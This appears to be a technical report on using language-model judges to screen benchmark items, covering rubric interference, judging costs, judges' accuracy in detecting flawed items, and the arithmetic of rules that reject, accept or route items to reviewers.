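Making the wording stricter improves accuracy no more reliably than making it longer. Peng and colleagues added an instruction to pass a criterion only if the evidence was explicit and complete. On the coding records, this raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. An instruction to accept equivalent wording lowered accuracy for five of the six judges. A team therefore has to test its wording on the judge it will use, and again if it changes judges.

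### How one verdict affects another

Even when a criterion is well written, the judge's verdict on it can change if the judge applies other criteria at the same time. Psychologists have documented a *halo effect* in human raters, in which their overall impression of a person or a piece of work affects how they rate its separate qualities. A screening judge could make similar errors. It may overlook a missing number because the question is neatly formatted and comes with a worked solution. Or it may flag a question for safety because of a crude joke, and then also wrongly find the wording ambiguous.

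Joint judging, with all the criteria in one call as in Cookie-Bench, can also cause such effects because earlier verdicts remain in the context. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (August 2026) uses the term *rubric interference* for any change in a verdict caused by the other criteria in the prompt. Interference is broader than halo, which would push scores in the same direction. In one example from the paper, joint judging raised a reply's comprehension score from 3 to 4 and lowered its factual support score from 3 to 2.

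The researchers used four tests, each of which keeps the text and the criterion fixed and changes only the other criteria:

- *Expansion* compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in the full set.
- *Subsetting* compares a smaller set with a larger one that contains it.
- *Reordering* keeps the same set and changes its order.
- *Noise* adds criteria that belong to unrelated conversations.

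They applied the tests to chatbot replies from three datasets. HealthBench contains medical conversations with an average of 11.5 pass-or-fail criteria each. ResearchQA contains scientific questions, with each criterion scored from 0 to 4. FLASK has three fixed skills, each scored from 1 to 5. The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B, and they judged each reply on at most ten criteria. The table gives results for the largest judge, Qwen3-32B, on the three tests with published figures. An exact match means every verdict on a reply stayed the same.

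| Test | HealthBench: verdicts unchanged | HealthBench: exact match | ResearchQA: verdicts unchanged | ResearchQA: exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion | 88.7% | 36% | 72.0% | 25% |
| Reordering | 90.0% | 42% | 74.0% | 22% |
| Noise | 89.2% | 42% | 72.6% | 20% |

Random variation can't explain these differences, because every judge agreed with itself at a rate of at least 0.98 when the researchers repeated the evaluation. Extra reasoning may not help. In a preliminary test on ResearchQA, Qwen3-14B had an exact-match rate of 22 percent when it reasoned at length before responding and 23 percent when it didn't.

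The 36 percent figure looks worse than the rate of changed verdicts because even a modest rate per verdict adds up across a reply. If 88.7 percent of verdicts stay the same and the changes fall independently, all ten verdicts on a reply will stay the same about 30 percent of the time. With seven criteria, the figure would be 43 percent, so more than half of the candidates would have at least one changed verdict. This estimate is probably too pessimistic for a screen in which most candidates plainly pass most criteria.

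Judging criteria in small groups may not stop them from interfering with each other. On HealthBench, Qwen3-32B's verdicts matched the ones it gave when judging each criterion separately 89.5 percent of the time with two criteria in the prompt and 88.4 percent with eight, so nearly all the interference appeared with the second criterion. But on ResearchQA, whose criteria are scored, the average difference from the separate score grew from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight.

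The paper's remedy, SARA, trains a judge to give the same verdicts when it evaluates all the criteria together as when it evaluates each one separately. The judge writes a joint evaluation, and a program splits this into one passage per criterion. A slowly updated copy of the judge then processes each passage with only the relevant criterion in its prompt. Training moves the judge's word probabilities towards those of the copy, while a second objective preserves the response format. The training shuffles the criteria, sometimes adds unrelated ones, and needs no human labels.

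On ResearchQA, this raised the exact match from 22 to 59 percent for Qwen3-8B and from 25 to 42 percent for Qwen3-32B. On HealthBench, the dataset whose pass-or-fail criteria most resemble a screen's, the exact match rose from 22 to 34 percent for Qwen3-8B but stayed at 36 percent for Qwen3-32B. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so a team can't use it with judges available only through a company's interface.

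The researchers also measured Qwen3-14B's attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, in ten ResearchQA samples. Before training, about 17 percent of the model's attention during its analysis of the second criterion went to its analysis of the first. Training cut this to 5 percent. This fits the idea that earlier analyses influence later verdicts, although ten samples are too few to settle it.

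### Whether joint verdicts are worse

A changed verdict isn't necessarily wrong, so these tests can't show which way of judging is more accurate. The paper's comparison with GPT-4.1, a reference judge on HealthBench, was also inconclusive. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often when it judged the criteria separately (83.0 percent) than when it judged them jointly (81.5 percent). But Qwen3-8B agreed with it more often when judging jointly, 77.3 percent against 72.9. SARA lowered Qwen3-8B's joint figure to 73.1 percent, even though it made the model's verdicts more consistent.

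Human labels are a better standard. Peng and colleagues compared judging one criterion per call with judging several, using six judges on a fifth of RuVerBench. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet ones. For research reports, which average about 7,100 tokens (words or parts of words), judging criteria together changed balanced accuracy by −6.5 to +2.3 points. For coding records, which average about 49,400 tokens, every judge lost accuracy once a call contained four or five criteria, and GLM-5.1 lost 35 points with five.

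The coding figures are noisy. The sample held only about 170 criteria, perhaps 30 of them unmet, and one judge gained 6.6 points with three criteria per call but lost 15.4 with four. Still, losses this large and widespread are unlikely to be due to chance. They suggest that joint judging is riskiest when the evidence is scattered through a long text, as it is in a programming task with a folder of files but not in a two-sentence arithmetic question.

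Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found that judging criteria separately or together made little difference to their conclusions. They mainly wanted to compare language models with classifiers that return probabilities instead of text. In September 2026 they had three inexpensive language models judge 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, first one criterion at a time and later with all of a text's criteria in one call. The language models' accuracy differed significantly from that of one classifier, Jev, in 8 of 27 comparisons when they judged the criteria separately and in 7 of 27 when they judged them together.

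This result is compatible with interference, since a judge can reverse many verdicts and keep the same accuracy if it corrects as many errors as it introduces. That would still be a nuisance for a benchmark, because the order of the criteria in the prompt would partly determine which candidates survive. The two sets of runs were also eight days apart, and the companies may have updated the models in between.

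The evidence on halo itself comes from essay marking. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, preregistered hypotheses and methods, then had 12 models mark Portuguese and English essays. Halo in this study is the correlation that remains between an essay's marks for separate qualities after a statistical model accounts for the essay's quality and the marker's severity. It averaged 0.26 across the models on the Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained human markers on English essays. By the preregistered criterion, the models narrowly showed more halo than people.

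That comparison mixed two exams, so Sunkavalli had the judges mark the English essays on the same qualities as the human markers and analysed all the marks together. This reversed the result, with the median judge showing less halo than both human markers. On one set of essays, the median judge had a halo of 0.19 and the humans had 0.36 and 0.47. On the other, the figures were 0.37 for the median judge and 0.53 and 0.59 for the humans. No judge had a higher halo than the more halo-prone human on either set.

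The human halo figures also depended on how the statistical model was fitted (its calibration). The same markers' halo ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed their marks alone, and from 0.36 to 0.59 when the analysis included the judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't be compared, and Sunkavalli considers it unresolved whether models or people show more halo.

A later, exploratory test with six of the cheaper judges is more useful for screening. When each quality had its own call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and it fell for five of the six judges. Both figures come from the same essays and judges, so this comparison avoids the mismatch between exams. It suggests that separate calls remove about half of the halo.

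These results support using separate calls by default, especially for long candidates and hard criteria, but they don't show that joint judging always reduces accuracy. None of the studies used candidate benchmark items, so a team can't assume it will see effects of the same size in its own pool.

### What separate calls cannot fix

A judge that misreads a candidate will usually misread it again in the next call. Suppose a question says "give the time in minutes after noon" and the judge overlooks this phrase. In separate calls, it may flag the question as ambiguous, as lacking an answer format and as having a wrong key. All three flags come from one mistake, so a rule that treats them as independent evidence would overstate the case against the question. Using a different model as a second judge helps less than expected, because different models often make the same errors.

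Judging each criterion in a separate call also can't fix criteria that overlap, such as Cookie-Bench's "clear intent" and "logical completeness". The remedy is to assign each flaw to one criterion and tell the judge to ignore it under the others.

There is some evidence that models apply different standards when asked about different criteria. Haldar and colleagues had the model judge each quality in a separate call and looked for internal features that were active mainly on summaries the experts had rated well or badly. Each quality had its own set of such features. The verdicts can still be wrong, as the fluency scores showed.

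Judging criteria separately can discard useful context. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* acknowledges that related criteria may provide context that improves a verdict, and its method can't distinguish this from harmful interference. For example, a judge that has just identified which diagram a question refers to may be more likely to detect that the diagram is missing. Agreement with separate verdicts therefore measures consistency, and only labels from people can show whether the verdicts are correct.

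### Seven calls or one

Judging 10,000 candidates on each of seven criteria separately takes 70,000 calls instead of 10,000. The bill rises less than sevenfold, because the judge writes about the same number of verdicts and reasons either way, and providers usually charge more for text a model writes than for text it reads.

Suppose a candidate item has 300 tokens, the general instructions have 150, and each of the seven criteria has 250 and needs an 80-token response. Suppose also that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. Judging all seven criteria in one call takes 2,200 input tokens and 560 output tokens, which together cost as much as 5,000 input tokens. Judging them in separate calls takes 4,900 input tokens and 560 output tokens, which together cost as much as 7,700 input tokens. Separate judging is therefore about 1.5 times as expensive.

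The runs by Rao and Callison-Burch imply similar ratios. Separate judging cost about 1.8 times as much as joint judging with GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 1.2 times as much with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The DeepSeek figure is probably too low, because the service that routed the requests charged a larger markup during the joint runs. At list prices, the ratio would have been about 1.6.

Longer candidates make separate judging more expensive relative to joint judging. If the candidate in the example had 20,000 tokens, separate judging would cost nearly six times as much. Many providers discount opening text that they have recently processed, so the prompt should begin with the instructions and the candidate and end with the criterion. A 90 percent discount on the repeated text lowers the ratio to about 1.5. This saving matters because joint judging looks riskiest for long candidates.

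A team that still wants the saving can test joint judging on 100 candidates. About half should be a random draw from the pool, and the rest should have known flaws spread across the criteria. If the team doesn't have enough flawed candidates, it can make some by deleting a number from a sound question or adding a requirement that contradicts another.

The judge assesses all 100 candidates twice using a separate call for each criterion, then twice using one call for all the criteria, listed in a different order each time. With seven criteria, this takes 1,600 calls. The team applies its screening rule to each run and counts how many candidates change between rejection, acceptance and human review. The differences between the two separate-call runs show how many changes to expect from chance alone. A reviewer then reads every candidate whose outcome differs between the separate-call and single-call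 runs and decides which outcome was right, without knowing which method produced which outcome.

Joint judging is a reasonable choice if it changes about as many outcomes as repeating the separate run does, if reordering the criteria makes little difference, and if it catches as many of the known flaws as separate judging does. Suppose instead that two separate runs differ on 2 candidates, a joint run differs from the first separate run on 9, and the reviewer prefers the separate outcome for 7 of those 9. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18 percent of the time. The team would have no good reason to switch to joint judging, although the test wouldn't prove that it is worse.

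If none of the 50 randomly drawn candidates changes its outcome, the true rate of change could still be as high as 7 percent, or 700 candidates in a pool of 10,000. A large project should therefore follow a good result with a larger random sample.

If joint judging fails the test, the team can still put the soft criteria in one call and give each hard criterion its own call. With Cookie-Bench's four hard and three soft criteria, that would take five calls instead of seven. Interference among the soft criteria could send a sound candidate to a reviewer or let a flawed one through, but it couldn't cause a rejection without a person seeing it.

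## How well language models recognise flawed items

Separate calls are worth paying for only if their verdicts are usually right. The largest published test of this used one call per criterion. Balepur and colleagues compared 23 models' verdicts with 8,042 human judgments to validate BenchMarker, their toolkit for checking multiple-choice questions. To find writing flaws, the judge model reads each question 19 times, once for each rule in a rubric that educators have used for more than two decades. Each prompt contains one rule, its definition, three questions that break it, three that follow it, and an instruction to pass borderline cases.

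Most of the human judgments concern these writing rules, with 3,419 on questions from 12 AI benchmarks and 4,123 on university exams in subjects such as psychology and mathematics. Another 271 concern shortcuts, which are options that give the answer away. To find shortcuts, BenchMarker has strong models answer from the options alone and guess the missing question. If they choose the right option but guess the wrong question, BenchMarker counts the item as flawed. The judge only decides whether the guessed question matches the real one, which is a narrower task than spotting a flaw unaided.

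### What GPT-5 and Gemini caught

The table compares GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with a program that passes every item. The last two columns are estimates, to the nearest 5 percent, calculated from the published accuracy and F1 score (which combines precision and recall).

| Test | Accuracy of passing everything | Judge | Accuracy | Kappa | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 64% | GPT-5 | 82% | 0.61 | 75% | 75% |
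| Shortcuts | 64% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0.43 | 90% | 55% |
| Writing rules, AI benchmarks | 74% | GPT-5 | 81% | 0.50 | 60% | 65% |
| Writing rules, AI benchmarks | 74% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 0.53 | 65% | 65% |
| Writing rules, student exams | 93% | GPT-5 | 87% | 0.30 | 50% | 30% |
| Writing rules, student exams | 93% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 0.33 | 60% | 30% |

On the student exams, none of the 23 models beat the 93 percent accuracy of answering "not flawed" every time. GPT-5 was 87 percent accurate. It caught about half of the flaws, whereas always answering "not flawed" catches none, but most of its flags were wrong. In every 1,000 verdicts, there were about 75 real violations. GPT-5 flagged roughly 131 cases, 38 correctly and 93 incorrectly, and missed the other 37 violations.

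Most of the fall in GPT-5's kappa, from 0.50 on the AI benchmarks to 0.30 on the exams, comes from the lower base rate of flaws in the exams. GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 12 percent of the sound cases on the AI benchmarks and about 10 percent on the exams. If it had made errors on the exams at the same rates as on the AI benchmarks, its kappa there would have been about 0.33. A team whose candidates are mostly sound should therefore expect results closer to the exam rows, even if its questions look more like the AI benchmarks.

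With a false-flag rate of 10 percent for each rule, a question that broke none of the 19 rules would still collect nearly two false flags on average. Educators treat a question with two or more violations as unacceptable. This casts some doubt on the toolkit's estimates of how common flaws are in published benchmarks, although those estimates use the best-performing model for each rule, which should make fewer mistakes than GPT-5 alone.

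Some of the errors counted against the judges in the table may be errors in the labels. One researcher labelled the AI-benchmark questions, and a second relabelled 50 cases per rule. They disagreed on up to 15 percent of the cases for each rule. Balepur and colleagues also selected these questions partly by GPT-5's verdicts, taking up to ten flagged and ten unflagged questions per dataset for each check so that rare flaws would appear. Flagged questions are therefore over-represented, and GPT-5's recall in an ordinary pool is probably lower than the table shows. The exam labels already existed and don't have this selection bias.

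### Rules that models apply well and badly

Balepur and colleagues break down results by rule for only one model, Command R, an open-weight model from Cohere. Its agreement with people ranged from nearly perfect to hardly better than chance, depending on the rule.

| Rule | Kappa |
|---|---|
| No "none of the above" option | 0.94 |
| No "all of the above" option | 0.82 |
| Numerical options in ascending order | 0.74 |
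| Question not framed negatively | 0.59 |
| Wrong options plausible | 0.40 |
| Wording clear and unambiguous | 0.35 |
| Exactly one best answer | 0.26 |
| No unnecessary information | 0.13 |
| Right answer doesn't combine elements repeated across the wrong ones | 0.09 |

Command R did best on rules that can be checked from a question's surface features, but a short program can check most of those at no cost. It did worse on the flaws that most need a judge. To decide whether a question has exactly one best answer, the judge has to work out whether any other option is also correct, which means solving the question. To decide whether information is unnecessary, it has to know what the question is meant to test.

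These figures are only a rough guide. Kappa depends on how common each violation was, and Command R is a 2024 model that scored 0.38 overall on the AI benchmarks, against GPT-5's 0.50. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also well behind the models of late 2026. Better models should find second correct answers more often, because they can solve more questions. It is less clear that they will improve much on rules such as "no unnecessary information", where the rule is as much a source of difficulty as the question.

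SAQUET, the exam checker, combines simple programs with GPT-5. On the student exams, it caught about as many flaws as GPT-5 alone, with a precision of roughly 55 percent instead of 30. However, its designers had tuned it on those same exams. On the AI benchmarks, its kappa was only 0.28, well below GPT-5's.

Some criteria depend on information that isn't in the item. BenchMarker also checks whether a question is already online, by giving a judge the results of a web search. With Google and GPT-5, precision was 86 percent, but the judge caught fewer than 60 percent of the questions that people had found online. The search caused some of these misses. Its results often left out the page with the question, so even a judge that made the right decision whenever Google returned anything would have been only 80 percent accurate.

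### The 98 percent figure from GSM8K

Truong and colleagues report a much better result. OpenAI's o1 reviewed the first 100 questions of GSM8K and identified invalid questions with 98 percent precision. But o1 saw several models' responses as well as each question and its answer key, so it could recognise the grading faults that made up 93 percent of the invalid questions. When new candidates are screened, there are no responses to show the judge. Without the grading faults, the sample contains about one ambiguous question and one wrong answer key, too few to measure how well o1 finds either.

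Truong and colleagues give no recall figure for o1, and their precision figure of 98 percent is puzzling because the sample had only about 30 invalid questions. If o1 had caught all 30, its precision would have been 100 percent with no false flags and 97 percent with one. Perhaps 98 percent is the accuracy, meaning that 98 of the 100 verdicts were right. In that case o1 missed at most two invalid questions, for a recall of at least 93 percent. But any it missed could have been the ambiguous question and the one with the wrong key, so a judge that recognised only grading faults would have scored just as well.

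GSM8K is also easy for strong models, and Truong and colleagues recommend using a judge this way to find ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys only on such benchmarks. When the judge can't solve a question, a disagreement with the key is more likely to be the judge's mistake.

### Auditing whole tasks

Two systems from 2026 examine programming and research tasks along with their reference solutions, grading programs and software environments. This gives a model more information than a question and an answer key would, because it can notice inconsistencies between the parts.

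In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) present BenchGuard, which gives a language model all the parts of a task in one prompt and has it list the defects. They ran it on the 102 tasks of ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of scientific data analysis that nine subject experts had helped to check. One task required a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation for writing molecules as strings of characters, but the grading program searched the list for drug names, so anyone who followed the instruction would have failed.

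The benchmark's authors confirmed 12 defects of this sort that BenchGuard had found. BenchGuard can therefore find real problems that careful reviewers missed, but this result doesn't measure how many it overlooks, because all 12 came from its own audit.

BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark, provides a fairer test. Experts working independently of BenchGuard had revised 17 of its 50 tasks, and Tu and colleagues split these revisions into 24 separate issues. BenchGuard matched 20 of them (83.3 percent), counting an issue as matched if any of five models found it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched 13 (54 percent), and the others matched between 8 and 12. When at least three models had to agree, the total fell to 11.

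Another language model judged whether each of BenchGuard's findings matched an issue that an expert had identified. Tu and colleagues checked the exact matches by hand and found no errors, but with two other models as judges, BenchGuard would have received credit for 19 and 17 issues instead of 20.

A single system may be able to match the five-model total. Tu and colleagues packaged their method as instructions for coding agents, which are programs that let a model open files and run commands. OpenAI's Codex matched 20 of the 24 BIXBench issues by itself, and Anthropic's Claude Code matched 14. On ScienceAgentBench, Claude Code recovered 10 of the 12 defects and Codex recovered 7. These samples are too small to be a good reason to prefer either tool.

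Of the 24 BIXBench issues, 21 were missing or ambiguous requirements, so these figures are also the best available evidence on how well models detect ambiguity in expert material. Models seem to detect it more easily when another part of the task reveals it. In one task, the reference program removed two samples that the instruction never mentioned, and all five models noticed, although the experts had not marked it. In another, the phrase "frequency ratio" could mean more than one thing, and no model matched the experts' correction. A judge that screens plain questions has no reference program to compare with the wording, so it may do worse than these figures suggest.

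*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes the second system, Auto Benchmark Audit, which used Claude Code with Opus 4.7 to inspect a much larger set of 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It flagged a major issue, one that makes the task unsolvable, in 25.7 percent of them. It flagged only minor issues, which someone with enough expertise could work around, in another 15.1 percent. Major issues were least common in mathematics (13 percent) and coding (14 percent) and most common in medical and safety benchmarks (about 42 percent each).

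Wang and colleagues estimated the audit's recall by comparing its findings with corrections that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2 had proposed without seeing the audit. The corrections covered 21 separate issues. The audit found 14 of them (67 percent) exactly and 3 more approximately. With so few issues, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 83 percent.

This audit used the older Opus 4.6 and had records of AI systems attempting the tasks. New candidates have no such records unless the team makes some. On benchmarks that Wang and colleagues audited both with and without these records, the audits without them identified, on average, only 53 percent of the major issues reported with them. Recall on new candidates may therefore be well below 67 percent.

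Auto Benchmark Audit, an agent that can explore files, did only slightly better than BenchGuard, which uses a single prompt. When both used Opus 4.6, Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. On ScienceAgentBench, each recovered 10 of the 12 defects.

### How many findings were false alarms

Neither team measured its system's false-alarm rate, the share of sound tasks that the system flags. Doing so would require a set of tasks that people had established to be sound. Both teams instead checked how many of the reported findings were real.

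Wang and colleagues reviewed 56 major findings by hand. They fully confirmed 73 percent and at least partly confirmed 91 percent, so 9 to 27 percent were false alarms. For 30 minor findings, the figures were 63 and 83 percent. Precision was higher, at 92 percent, for 25 major findings on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified, where the audit also had records of attempts.

If 27 percent of the 8,819 tasks with major findings (about 2,400) were sound, the headline share of tasks with a confirmed major issue would drop from 25.7 percent to about 19 percent. This correction is rough because some tasks had several findings, any one of which would be enough, and because the 56 came from 12 prominent benchmarks, so precision on the other 156 benchmarks could be quite different.

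BenchGuard raised more false alarms. Its five models reported 383 findings on the 50 BIXBench tasks, and 272 of these didn't match any of the experts' issues even partly. Some could still have been real defects that the experts had missed, so Tu and colleagues sorted all 272:

| Type of finding | Number |
|---|---|
| Generic complaint about the grading, with no demonstrated effect on scores | 112 |
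| Dispute over a defensible scientific choice | 48 |
| Request for information that the environment already supplies | 44 |
| Valid clarification that wouldn't affect scores | 44 |
| Strong evidence of a real inconsistency | 24 |

The 24 strong findings concerned problems in five tasks. If the findings in the first three rows count as false alarms, then 204 of the 383 findings (53 percent) were false alarms. For Opus 4.6 alone, the share was 33 of 66 (50 percent).

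This may be acceptable for BenchGuard's intended use. Each finding points to specific evidence, and Tu and colleagues went through the whole set in under an hour. The five-model audit cost less than $15. But the findings would be a poor basis for automatic rejection. Each model averaged between about one and two findings per task, so dropping every task with a finding would probably discard most of the benchmark.

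### Fail verdicts are less reliable than passes

A check on a much newer judge shows a similar weakness. In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. GPT-6.1 Sol judged most of the results, one true-or-false criterion at a time. It judged the assistants' output rather than benchmark items, but the judgments took the same form as in a screen.

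People reassessed a sample of the judge's cases without seeing its verdicts, and 278 cases ended with a clear human label. The judge's verdicts matched 89.9 percent of these labels (kappa 0.75), which is far better than any model did on BenchMarker's writing rules. The human labels matched 186 of the judge's 198 passes (94 percent) but only 64 of its 80 fails (80 percent).

GPT-6.1 Sol wrongly passed 12 of the 76 cases that people failed (16 percent) and wrongly failed 16 of the 202 that people passed (8 percent), so it was more likely to make a mistake on bad cases than on good ones. Its fail verdicts were still less reliable than its pass verdicts because good cases outnumbered bad ones, not because the model was too strict.

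A typical pool of candidates may contain an even smaller share of flawed items than this sample did. If 10 percent were flawed and the judge's error rates stayed the same, only about 54 percent of its fail verdicts would be right. This figure is approximate because Koc and colleagues chose the sample partly by the judge's verdicts, which affects the error rates, but fail verdicts would certainly be right less often in a pool with a smaller share of flaws.

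On safety criteria the gap was wider. People confirmed 81 of the judge's 84 passes but only 10 of its 17 fails. With so few cases, the true share of correct fails could be anywhere from 36 to 78 percent. These criteria concerned an assistant's conduct, such as whether it kept private information out of an email, so a judge might do better at recognising a harmful question. Still, Cookie-Bench rejects requests on safety, among other criteria, without human review. A team that plans to do the same should check its judge's safety flags first.

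### Hard items that look flawed

If false flags fall mainly on difficult items, removing the flagged items makes a benchmark easier, which was a risk with ClaimDB's strict panel. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) found this effect in a study of two grammar benchmarks, BLiMP and QFrBLiMP. BLiMP contains pairs of nearly identical English sentences, of which only one is supposed to be acceptable, and QFrBLiMP is a counterpart for Quebec French. Some pairs are bad because native speakers disagree with the benchmark's label for which sentence is acceptable.

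One way to look for bad pairs is to have models choose the acceptable sentence in each pair and flag any pair where they disagree with the answer key. A panel of models flagged 1.7 percent of the BLiMP pairs this way, but 5.5 percent were bad, so the panel caught less than a third of the bad pairs even if every flag was correct. On the French set, models that chose between the sentences caught 38 to 46 percent of the bad pairs. The most successful method there was a panel of this kind, but its F1 score of 0.366 implies that only about a third of its flags were correct.

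Changing the question put to the models raised recall but lowered precision. When they rated each sentence separately, recall rose to between 38 and 52 percent on BLiMP and between 68 and 75 percent on the French set. They also found more of the bad BLiMP pairs when they were shown the answer key and asked whether native speakers would agree with it. No method was more useful than a single human judge.

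Deleting every flagged pair would also remove some sound pairs from the benchmark. These weren't a random selection, and removing them made the benchmark easier for language models. This is probably because a model that screens pairs by choosing the acceptable sentence is in effect taking the test. It flags a sound pair whenever it gets the answer wrong, so the screen removes the pairs that models find hard. A screen that has the judge solve each question and compare its answer with the key would have the same bias.

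A judge that only looks for ambiguity may have a milder version of this problem. If it doesn't know a field's conventions, it can find two readings of a question where a specialist would see one. The 48 findings in which BenchGuard flagged defensible scientific choices look like mistakes of this kind. Some of the major issues that Auto Benchmark Audit reported in 42 percent of medical tasks could also be such mistakes, although Wang and colleagues attribute the high rates in such fields to complicated environments and grading. Their hand check doesn't separate the fields, so it doesn't show how much of the difference between medicine and mathematics comes from the tasks and how much from the auditor.

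## The rule for rejecting, accepting and routing, with its arithmetic

If a judge flags an item as flawed when it is only difficult, a reviewer can correct the mistake, unless a rule deletes flagged items before anyone reads them.

Suppose a screen has *k* criteria, of which *h* are hard and the rest soft. For each candidate, the rule is:

1. Reject it if the judge flags any of the *h* hard criteria.
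2. Accept it if the judge flags none of the *k* criteria.
3. Otherwise, route it to a reviewer.

The rule rejects any candidate with a hard flag, even if it passes every other criterion. It accepts candidates with no flags and routes those with only soft flags to reviewers. Reviewers therefore never see a false hard flag in their ordinary work.

Let *f* be the chance that the judge wrongly flags a sound item on any one criterion. If its mistakes on different criteria are independent, a sound item passes all *k* criteria with probability (1 − *f*)^*k* and avoids automatic rejection with probability (1 − *f*)^*h*. With seven criteria and 3 percent false flags on each, a sound item passes them all with probability 0.97^7, or about 81 percent, so the judge fails to accept nearly one in five sound items.

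### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a team has 1,000 candidates, of which 800 are sound, 100 fail one hard criterion and 100 fail one soft criterion. There are four hard criteria and three soft ones, as in Cookie-Bench. The judge wrongly flags 3 percent of the criteria that an item meets and catches 80 percent of the flaws. This is fairly good compared with the judge that Bhushan and colleagues used, which caught about 71 percent of ill-formed items, and with GPT-5, which wrongly flagged about 10 percent of sound cases on BenchMarker's writing rules.

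- *Sound items.* The judge accepts 800 × 0.97^7 = 646. It flags at least one hard criterion on 800 × (1 − 0.97^4) = 92, which the rule rejects. The other 62 have only soft flags and go to reviewers.
- *Items with a hard flaw.* One of these escapes rejection only if the judge misses the flaw and raises no false flag on the other three hard criteria. The chance of that is 0.2 × 0.97^3, or 18 percent, so the rule rejects 82. Acceptance also requires no false flag on the three soft criteria, which gives 100 × 0.2 × 0.97^6 = 17. About 2 go to reviewers.
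- *Items with a soft flaw.* False flags on hard criteria reject 100 × (1 − 0.97^4) = 11. The judge accepts 100 × 0.2 × 0.97^6 = 17, and the other 72 go to reviewers.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound (800) | 646 | 92 | 62 |
| Hard flaw (100) | 17 | 82 | 2 |
| Soft flaw (100) | 17 | 11 | 72 |
| Total | 680 | 185 | 135 |

Some rows and columns are off by one because of rounding.

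The share of flawed items falls from 20 percent in the pool to 5 percent among those accepted, and people read 135 items instead of 1,000. But half of the rejected items are sound. Another 11 have only a soft flaw, which a reviewer might have fixed.

### When mistakes fall on the same items

Independence is convenient to assume but probably false. When models marked essays on several qualities, Sunkavalli found halo correlations between 0.15 and 0.49, depending on the model.

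When false flags tend to fall on the same items, the screen loses fewer sound items at a given false-flag rate. The four hard criteria would reject 96 of the 800 sound items (12 percent) if their false flags never fell on the same item, and 24 (3 percent) if they always fell on the same items. The figure of 92, which assumes the flags are independent, is close to the worst case.

However, dependence also changes which items the benchmark loses. Suppose 80 of the 800 sound items have unusual wording, and on each criterion the judge wrongly flags 21 percent of these and 1 percent of the other 720. The average false-flag rate is still 3 percent. The rule now rejects 77 sound items instead of 92, but 49 of them are unusually worded. The judge accepts 93 percent of the ordinary items and 19 percent of the unusual ones. Unusually worded items therefore fall from 10 percent of the sound candidates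 to about 2 percent of the sound items accepted automatically.

A team can avoid the independence assumption by running the whole screen on items it knows are sound and counting how many the rule rejects. It should do this separately for any kind of item it particularly wants to keep.

### Changing the pool or the rule

The next table gives the results of changing one thing at a time. Numbers in brackets show how many accepted items are flawed and how many rejected items are sound.

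| Change | Accepted (flawed) | Rejected (sound) | Routed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 680 (33) | 185 (92) | 135 |
| No automatic rejection | 680 (33) | 0 | 320 |
| 20 hard and 20 soft flaws instead of 100 of each | 782 (7) | 129 (110) | 89 |
| Ten more soft criteria | 501 (25) | 185 (92) | 314 |
| Ten more hard criteria | 501 (25) | 399 (278) | 100 |
| Flags on two hard criteria needed to reject | 680 (33) | 12 (4) | 309 |
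| Second judge must confirm a hard flag, errors independent | 680 (33) | 67 (3) | 253 |
| Second judge must confirm a hard flag, errors correlated | 680 (33) | 115 (39) | 206 |

Without automatic rejection, reviewers read 185 more items and can recover the 92 sound ones, or one for every two extra reviews. At three minutes each, the extra reviews take about nine hours. They don't catch the 33 flawed items among those accepted, because the judge didn't flag them.

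When fewer items are flawed, the number of rejected items falls much less than the number of flawed ones, and 86 percent of the rejected items are sound. Automatic rejection therefore becomes harder to defend as a team's contributors get better at writing items.

The rows with ten more criteria assume that no candidate fails any of the new ones, so they show only the effect of false flags on those criteria. The number of sound items accepted drops from 646 to 477. The difference goes to reviewers if the new criteria are soft, but if they are hard, the rule rejects 278 sound items, more than a third of those in the pool. If each of the 19 writing rules that Balepur and colleagues apply falsely flagged 3 percent of faultless questions, only 56 percent of those questions would pass them all.

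If requiring two flags means requiring them on two different hard criteria, the rule rejects almost nothing. Each bad item in the example has one flaw, so the second flag would normally have to be a mistake.

Asking a second judge to confirm each hard flag works better, but how much better depends on how often the two judges make the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, the rule would reject only 3 sound items. In practice, judges' errors overlap. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compared nine models' labels for 1,000 items and found 51 that all nine got wrong, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. With that correlation, the second judge in the example would repeat 41 percent of the first one's false flags, and the rule would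 reject 39 sound items. This figure is rough because the correlation comes from a different task, but it suggests that a second judge prevents more than half of the losses, though not nearly all.

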